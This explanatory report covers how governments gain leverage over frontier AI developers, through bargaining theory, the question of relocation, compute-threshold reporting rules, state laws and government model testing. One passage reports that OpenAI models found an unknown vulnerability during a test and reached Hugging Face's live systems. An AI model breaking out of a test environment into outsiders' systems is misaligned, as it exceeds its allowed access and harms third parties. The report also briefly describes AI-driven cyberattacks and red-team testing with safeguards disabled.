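# How governments steer frontier AI companies, and what this does to the balance of power

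## What do governments and frontier AI companies need from each other?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a company that builds one is called a frontier developer or, informally, a frontier lab. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise medical records or search a network for security holes. A bank and an intelligence agency can therefore buy the same product from the same company, which is a large part of why governments are so interested in so few companies.

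Most of these companies are American. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an article about countries without a frontier developer, gives the examples of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, which the rocket company SpaceX builds under the name SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also makes large models. In China, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the leading publishers of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Chinese models trail the American ones by a margin that varies with the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

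The sums of money have grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

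Much of that spending buys compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of the world's compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is probably less reliable, because the estimate draws on customs records, which are a poor guide to smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that chips smuggled through 2025 account for roughly a third of China's total compute.

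### What the companies depend on

A frontier developer needs seven things, and a state's hold over them varies a good deal.

| What the company needs | Who mainly supplies it | What a state can grant or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, one dominant manufacturer in Taiwan, cloud companies that rent chips out | Export and import licences |
| Electricity | Utilities and private power plants | Building permits, grid connections, approval of new plants |
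| Data | The public web, publishers, users | Rights under copyright and privacy law; access to public records |
| Skilled staff | Universities, rival companies, other countries | Visas and security clearances |
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders, cloud companies | Approval of share sales and foreign investors; public investment |
| Customers | Businesses and individuals, with governments a small part | Its own purchases; access to foreign markets |
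| Legal permission | The state alone | All of it |

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to one designer, Nvidia, and finds that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use and commonly rent them from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure measures who owns the chips, while the 72% above measures where they are, and the two are close only by coincidence. A government that wants to influence a developer through its chips can therefore go to the designer, the manufacturer or the cloud company instead of the developer itself.

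AI companies need electricity for their data centres, and this involves a different set of officials. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A new data centre needs a site, a grid connection and sometimes a new power plant. State and local authorities grant many of the approvals for these, so companies often have to satisfy them rather than the federal government.

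The bill for compute is also what makes the companies so hungry for capital. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, more than half of its revenue for those months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus, finds $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November. It is in no danger of running out of money soon, but commitments on that scale leave it dependent on growing revenue, or on investors' goodwill, for years. (The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which is a bad guide to the company's health: $72.4 billion of it mostly reflects the rising value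 of notes that investors can swap for Anthropic's own shares.)

Governments have some influence over this flow of money, since regulators must clear a public share sale and can block a foreign buyer. The cloud companies, which a frontier developer also has to avoid offending, probably have more influence. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it.

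Governments matter less to the companies' income than one might expect. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had announced moving at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the next quarter, on Mowshowitz's figures, which he considers disappointing. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can do damage in other ways, for instance through contractors who want to keep the Pentagon's business.

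Skilled staff may be the hardest thing on the list for a state to control, because it can grant or refuse them visas but cannot order them to do good research. The Chinese government has far more ways to compel a company than Washington does. Even so, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a Chinese lab that lost its best researchers after a state takeover could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Data is also hard to ration, because a model learns from material that other people have already published. Legislatures and courts decide what a developer may copy, often some time after the developer has copied it.

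Frontier AI companies need legal permission that only governments can give. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### What governments want in return

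Governments turn to frontier AI companies because almost no government could build equivalent models itself. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and conclude that only a handful of states can train models at the leading companies' pace. Even the American government, which could afford to train its own, buys from private developers.

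Military and intelligence agencies are the most eager customers. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Pentagon has said it wants "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several suppliers, after an uncomfortable experience relying on one.

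Cyber defence is a broader need, since hospitals and power companies share it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported the following March that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the attacks seen so far exploited familiar faults such as default passwords and unpatched software, so a government can do a lot for its cyber defence without any frontier model. But the models let a mediocre attacker mount more attacks, and defenders have to fix faults faster as a result.

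Economic strength is a motive for governments everywhere, and in China it may be the main one. The Cairo Review describes Chinese AI as an ecosystem that industrial policy has shaped for growth, with a national programme, "AI Plus", to spread the technology through industry, services and public administration. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms still earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

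Public safety covers the harm that a model might do to people who never agreed to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. Press reports described the models as "going rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object to that description and blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Either way, the victim was an outsider, and harm to outsiders is a common reason for governments to regulate an industry.

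Governments also want an advantage over rival states, which conflicts with some of their other aims. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping export controls, estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The sales would bring in money but shrink the American lead. Withholding models can also harm allies. When Anthropic switched its models off in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, presumably including some who were using the models for defence.

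### Learning, directing and owning

Leverage is the ability to change another party's choices by controlling something that party needs or fears losing. An authority that can refuse grid connections has leverage over a company even in years when it refuses none. Companies also have leverage over governments. For example, an army that plans its operations around one company's model gives that company a good deal of leverage.

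Visibility is what a government knows about a developer's models, training runs, security and plans. Coordinating authority is a government's power to make competing developers act together, by law, by convening them or by pressure. Companies have their own reasons to want someone to hold this power. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A company that did so would expect to fall behind its rivals, but an outside authority could in principle hold them all to the same pace.

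A government can learn what an AI company does, direct what it does, or own it, and it can do any one of these without the others. Public argument about "government control of AI" tends to conflate the three. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is mainly about learning. It invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, and it creates no licence that officials could refuse. When the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement later that month, the government was clearly directing Anthropic, though it owned no part of the company.

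An investor can also own a large stake in a company without directing it. Amazon holds nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). But on Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they like. A government that bought a stake of that size on ordinary terms, as the United States has done with the chipmaker Intel, might gain a financial interest but little say in how the company is run.

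The Cairo Review expects American policy to move from visibility to conditional permission to release models, then to integration with military and intelligence work, with outright seizure only if those fail or there is a crisis. This is plausible, but the progression need not be orderly. In June 2026 the United States went from inviting voluntary tests to restricting a named company's models in about two weeks.

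### The American course since 2023

The US government has changed direction twice in three years. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 national defence law, to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI Action Plan that favoured light regulation and fast construction of data centres. Federal intervention returned in 2026, first with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and then with the June order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that by mid-July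 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Officials met the six again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

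## What decides who has leverage over whom?

Governments bargained with large companies over mines, oil fields and car factories long before frontier AI companies existed, and scholars have several theories about who tends to win. Most of these theories explain the outcome mainly by what each side would lose if the talks failed.

### Investment that cannot move

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company can usually choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer generous terms. The company then spends heavily on shafts and equipment that it can't move elsewhere. After that, the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the mine, and the company will put up with a lot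 before it abandons what it has built. The pressure grows if the mine is more profitable than expected, because the original terms then look too generous. Local firms may also learn enough to replace the foreign one.

Chile's nationalisation of its copper mines in 1971 fits this account, although the two big American owners fared very differently. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no Chilean allies and got nothing.

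The theory fits less well outside mining and oil. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Stephen Kobrin tested it on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms that companies got, but the bargains lacked the built-in tendency to decay that he saw in extraction. Eden and colleagues suggest that this is because a manufacturer's know-how is hard to copy, and because a government that expects new technology from a company has a reason to keep treating it well. In Mexico, the government's bargaining position was strongest before the foreign carmakers arrived. The carmakers gained bargaining power once they had built ties with a network of local suppliers and dealers.

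A frontier AI company is partly like the mine and partly like the car factory. Its data centres are as immovable as a copper mine (though a cloud company often owns them), but its research is more like the carmaker's know-how. A government that seized a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would own a model that rivals might overtake within months, and it would still need the researchers to build a replacement. Vernon's argument therefore probably holds better for data centres than for the models that run in them.

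Vernon also wrote mainly about foreign companies, whereas the leading American developers are dealing with their own government. But *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his work, finds that his last book, published in 1998, extended the idea to companies and their home governments. Home governments had begun to ask their own multinationals, "What have you done for me lately?", and some European and Japanese companies were threatening to leave unless they received more privileges.

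### Investment that governments need

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, focused on the power companies have because they can choose not to invest. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* summarizes the argument of Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies make most of the decisions that produce jobs and growth, and voters punish governments when jobs and growth disappear. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to build a factory, so it has to make building one attractive. Officials who understand this will give business a "privileged position" without being bribed or even asked. Companies also lobby, but on Lindblom's account they would have a great deal of influence even if they didn't.

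Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory near Berlin. The state of Brandenburg, with about two and a half million people and a weak economy, stood to gain 12,000 jobs at the start and perhaps 40,000 later. Winning the factory meant rezoning land, clearing forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. But a government that badly wants an investment can still be slow to approve it. Environmental reviews and local objections held up the final permit, and the factory opened in March 2022, about eight months after Tesla had planned to start production.

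Lindblom probably overstated his case. Plenty of people besides business owners need inducements to do their jobs, and he underrated politicians' ability to influence investment, for example through taxes and interest rates. Still, the big American technology companies are spending so much on data centres that a government would soon see the effect on growth if it frightened them into cancelling much of it. But no single developer can convincingly threaten to stop building, because it would lose its customers to its rivals. The power Lindblom described therefore seems to belong to the industry as a whole, and more to the cloud companies, which do most of the building, than to the labs that rent from them.

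According to McNaugher's discussion of the book, Lindblom also suggested that governments could regain some control over companies that sell in ordinary markets by guaranteeing their profits. He had noticed that defence manufacturers accept a high degree of state direction on similar terms. Guaranteeing a frontier developer's profits would be expensive, because the guarantee would have to cover the company's enormous commitments to buy compute.

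### Control of the hubs

A state can also put pressure on a company through the suppliers and networks the company relies on. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that large economic networks tend to become lopsided, because new members join where the existing members already are and big operators have lower costs. Eventually most of the traffic passes through a few hubs that are very hard to avoid. Companies built these hubs for efficiency or market power, but a government with authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

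Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to collect the information that passes through a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch everyone. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. In AI policy terms, the panopticon effect gives a government visibility and the chokepoint effect gives it control.

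A government needs legal or physical authority over a network's hub to obtain information from it or shut others out of it, and it needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. SWIFT, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agree, they can obtain information from SWIFT and have it shut a country out. On the internet, the United States can oblige the big American companies to hand over information without asking its allies. But Farrell and Newman find that it has no domestic institutions for cutting other states off the internet. American companies and infrastructure are central to the internet too, so the difference from SWIFT is mostly legal.

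The AI industry has hubs in Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies. In principle, a government with authority over a cloud company could find out which customers are running very large training jobs and order the company to stop serving one of them. It would find it much harder to control something that many people can supply. For this reason, Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers from their theory. The exclusion should also cover open-weight models, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

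Farrell and Newman's theory is about states coercing foreigners. A government with the legal power to do so can order a company on its own territory to do what it wants, and may not need a hub. But a domestic company can sue, and its employees and customers vote. Farrell and Newman note that people at home often resist new powers of surveillance or exclusion because they fear the government will turn those powers on them.

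Companies can exploit network hubs too. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as an "actor" using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, and the actor need not be a state. A frontier developer that supplies thousands of organisations can learn a lot about how they work and cut them off.

### Dividing the gains

Drezner's phrase "bargaining advantage" has a fairly exact meaning in economics. An outside option is what a party would have if it walked away from a bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two equally powerful parties will settle on the division that makes the product of their gains, over and above their outside options, as large as possible. The product is largest when the gains are equal. Each side therefore gets its outside option plus half of what agreement adds:

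Company's share = C + (V − C − S) / 2

State's share = S + (V − C − S) / 2

Here V is the total value of an agreement, C is the value of the company's outside option, and S is the value of the state's. These values can be measured in money or anything else both sides care about, such as security, as long as it can be put on the same scale.

Suppose an agreement to supply a frontier model to the government is worth 100 to the two sides combined. Without it, the company would get 40 from its other customers, and the state would get 20 from using older software. The agreement therefore adds 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. If they split this gain equally, the company ends up with 60 and the state with 40.

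Now suppose the state can threaten to blacklist the company, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026, and that blacklisting would cut the company's outside option from 40 to 10. The company's share falls to 45 and the state's rises to 55, even though the state has offered nothing new. If, in addition, a rival developer is willing to serve the state on the state's terms, the state's outside option rises from 20 to 50. The company then gets 30 and the state gets 70.

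| Situation | Company's outside option | State's outside option | What agreement adds | Company gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, no rival | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Threat of blacklisting | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Threat and a willing rival | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Willing rival, no threat | 40 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The last row shows that a willing rival, without any threat, lowers the company's payoff by exactly as much as the blacklisting does. The split depends only on the gap between the two sides' outside options, with each side getting 50 plus or minus half the gap. A government can therefore get better terms from a developer by helping its competitors, which is legally much safer than punishing it. This alone is a good reason for the Pentagon to want several AI suppliers, as it says it does.

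The older theories also fit this formula, because each describes something that weakens a party's outside option. Vernon saw that sunk investment weakens the company's, and Lindblom argued that a state that depends on private investment has a poor one. A state that controls a hub can lower the outside option of anyone who needs the hub.

### Where the formula goes wrong

A threat changes the split only if the company believes the state would carry it out. Blacklisting a good supplier also hurts the state, which loses the supplier's product and may frighten other companies away from government work. If the state would also lose 30 from the blacklisting in the example, its outside option drops from 20 to −10, and the shares go back to 60 and 40. The threat helps the state only if carrying it out would hurt the company more than the state.

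The threat of blacklisting also gives the government less leverage if a court might block it. If both sides think there is an even chance that a judge would strike down the blacklisting before it did any harm, the company's expected outside option is 25 (halfway between 10 and 40), and the split is 52.5 to 47.5. In practice, a ruling may take months, and a company can lose many customers in the meantime even if it wins.

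The formula assumes that both sides know all the numbers. Suppose the state expects blacklisting to leave the company with 10, when in fact business from other customers would leave it with 60. The state will demand 55 for itself and offer the company 45, and the company will walk away. Together they end up with 80 instead of 100, although a deal existed that would have left both better off. Officials could easily make this mistake about an AI company. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after the Pentagon turned away from it, and few people could have forecast that with any confidence.

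A company may refuse some demands whatever the government offers. Its founders may object on principle to letting a model choose military targets, for example, or its best researchers may threaten to resign if it agrees. One can count these objections in the formula as a loss to the company from the deal, and if the loss is large enough, the company will prefer walking away to any agreement. But a government can't easily observe such a loss, and every company has a reason to exaggerate it, so officials may mistake a sincere refusal for a negotiating tactic.

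Companies and governments usually bargain repeatedly, and other parties are involved. Eden and colleagues treat their relations as a long series of bargains over many policies, in which governments also have to answer to unions and consumers and comply with international agreements. Agencies of one government can also want different things, as the National Security Agency and the Pentagon apparently did over Anthropic.

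Economists including Ken Binmore have raised a more technical objection, that an outside option should count only if taking it would be better than the deal. The company in the example would never walk away to 40 if it could have 50 by staying, so its threat to leave is empty. If both sides are equally patient and lose nothing while they talk, they should split the 100 equally in every row of the table. On this view, the harm a side suffers during the dispute matters more than what it would have afterwards. A blacklisting that is already driving away customers weakens the company on either account, while the prospect of one later may not. This view is probably the better guide to short disputes, in which neither side seriously expects a permanent break.

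### Could a frontier company leave?

A company that could move abroad would have much more bargaining power with the US government. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that AI companies have used the prospect of relocation to argue against regulation, but considers that prospect unrealistic. To escape American leverage, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. If it kept renting computing power from American cloud companies, the US government could still put pressure on it through them.

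The president could block most of this without asking Congress. Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and shipping them out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violating either is a crime for the company and for any bank or shipping firm that helps it.

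Moving in secret looks nearly impossible for a frontier developer. It would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects that it would lose its place at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and Washington could press chip manufacturers not to supply replacements by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Any international bank that wanted to keep its American business would have to turn the company away, so even paying salaries would be difficult. If the company took its model weights with it, investigators could easily guess the origin of a highly capable model that appeared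 abroad without a long training run.

Redwood Research's case is hypothetical, but the government's behaviour in 2026 makes its argument more believable. An administration that was willing to restrict which foreigners could use Anthropic's models would be very unlikely to let the whole company leave. Redwood Research expects the government to refuse even if the company wanted to move to an allied country, and points out that the United States has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran.

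The argument would be weaker if more of the world's compute were elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, and Redwood Research found no good figures for where each developer's share is. Large foreign data centres would help a departing company for a while, but it would soon need new chips. A supply of competitive chips that did not depend on American technology would matter more, but none is available yet on the scale a frontier developer needs. Redwood Research concedes that a company far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to withstand the losses.

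The US government's legal power to stop an AI company from moving abroad is less certain than its control over chips. American courts have ruled against President Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. Redwood Research responds that blocking a transaction is different because tariffs are taxes. This is a reasonable distinction, but a judge might ask what extraordinary foreign threat arises when an American company moves to Canada. The argument also depends on the president wanting to keep the company in the country, and a president in a bitter dispute with it might not.

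People are the hardest part of an AI company for a government to keep. The measures that Redwood Research describes would not stop individual researchers from leaving with their own savings, though it doubts that their knowledge would be enough for them to compete. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and caught up with OpenAI, but they had American chips and capital.

A company can also put pressure on a government without leaving the country. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program in the 1980s, foreign oil companies could not move the oil fields. According to Eden and colleagues, they moved their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and got the US government to take their side, and the programme failed. A frontier developer has similar but milder options. It can decline a government contract, delay a release or, as far as export licences allow,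 put its next data centre in another country. It would still be subject to American law, but each of these steps would harm the government's interests to some extent, and the developer can take them one at a time.

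## How does a government find out what an AI company is building?

A frontier AI company knows far more than any government about what it is training, how well it guards its models and what has gone wrong with them. Officials get most of their information from the companies, partly because laws require it and partly because the companies have agreed to let governments test their models.

### Reports under a defence law

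In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* made some of these reports compulsory. It covered any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model weights and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

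The order set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. A model met the threshold if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A computing cluster met the threshold if its machines were in a single data centre, had very fast connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This is a clear example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because the US government would have learned about foreign developers from their American suppliers.

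The legal basis was the Defense Production Act (DPA). Its section on information, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where necessary to administer the Act. PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *Title 50, §4555*, gives the penalty for wilful disobedience as a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both. Jail is presumably the more serious deterrent, since Anthropic took in $10,000 about every seven seconds in the first nine months of 2026.

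Because the Act concerns national defence, Commerce had to explain why the safety testing of general-purpose models was relevant. It answered in the Federal Register (2024) that defence manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software. The government therefore needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for that work, and what enemies might do with similar ones. The Act also expressly allows studies of what American industry can supply for defence. Commerce's argument is reasonable for questions about cyberattacks or stolen weights, but it would be hard to extend to every harm a model might do.

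The Commerce Department sent the companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed in September to require reports every quarter. A company would have had to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security whether it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or a large new computing cluster, in the next six months. If it did, it would have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months of one employee's time at each company if there were 15.

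The quarterly reports never began. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a president could make the same demands again with a new order.

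That depends on Congress keeping the DPA in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A Senate draft of a stopgap spending law moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the president signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A separate bill, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the powers to 2031. The power to demand information might outlast the others, because its wording keeps it in force for two years after the Act lapses. But a company could argue that by then very little of the Act would be left to administer.

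### How a compute threshold works, and how it ages

Regulators set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model because they can't measure how dangerous it is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often discover these only after training, when the model may already be in use. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance. Frontier training also needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure, so only a few companies cross the threshold and smaller ones avoid the paperwork.

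Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In practice, the company gets 40% of that maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Operations per second = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 4 × 10¹⁹

Time to reach 10²⁶ = 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster's theoretical maximum is 10²⁰ operations per second, the reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order. A company with only 20,000 such chips would not have had to report its cluster, but it would still have had to report a five-month training run.

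Algorithms improve, however, so reaching the same ability takes less compute each year. The true rate is uncertain and varies with the task, but suppose better methods halve the compute needed each year. After two years, a developer could match the original model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold, and would not have to report it.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to match the same model two years later |
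|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 145 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 17 hours |

The threshold will also come to cover too many companies. When Commerce proposed its rule, 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Belfield, writing in the same month, thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times the threshold, would be possible by 2030. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies whose models are far from the frontier. Both Belfield and Commerce expected the government to raise it over time. But no single number can solve both problems, because raising the threshold would exempt even more of the models that have become dangerous at low cost, and lowering it would cover even more companies far from the frontier.

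The wording of the threshold matters because developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Commerce's proposal counted this as training but applied the threshold to each "training run". A company that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold, even though training the model took 1.3 × 10²⁶ in total. Biden's order had counted the operations used to train the model, which makes this argument harder to make.

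Rules that count training operations miss computation at run time, however they are worded. A company can let a finished model work on a problem for hours, or have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best one, without any extra training operations. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or if companies learned to spread training across many sites. The executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capability instead of a count of training operations. A benchmark measures the danger more directly, but it can only be run on a trained model.

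### The state laws

Since the federal reports lapsed, the states have imposed the main binding duties on American developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and it explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

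Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is fairly narrow, covering deaths and injuries after the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, there were no reports of injuries, so the law arguably did not require OpenAI to notify the state.

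New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A company is unlikely to build a different model for each state and will probably organise its reporting around the shortest deadline.

California's deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the developer discovers it. This is a weakness, because a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

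### Government testing

A government that wants to check what a company reports about its model has to test the model itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In August 2024 CAISI, then under another name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Cairo Review reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI, now SpaceXAI, later joined them. The Commerce Department took down the page announcing this shortly after publishing it. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to a continuing argument inside the government about how to handle such models.

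These arrangements are voluntary, unlike the European Union's power to demand information from developers, so a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law. In practice, an American company may feel less free to do so. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and constant consultation around major launches. A company that needs export licences or hopes for government contracts would have reason to hesitate before being the first to withdraw.

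The British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some idea of what testers can find out. Kimi K3 completed just over half the steps of a simulated attack on average, while the leading American models completed almost nine-tenths. The testers didn't need permission to test Kimi K3, because anyone can download it. They tested the American models with the safeguards switched off, which an outsider usually can't do without the developer's help.

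That help greatly affects what a test measures. With its safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack a network that it could easily break into, so the test would reveal more about the safeguards than about the model's skill. A government needs to know the skill as well, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Even with that help, the average number of steps completed doesn't show how often a model finishes the whole attack, and defenders on a real network might notice the intruder partway through. The result also covers only one kind of danger, and a model that did badly on this test might still be good at designing pathogens.

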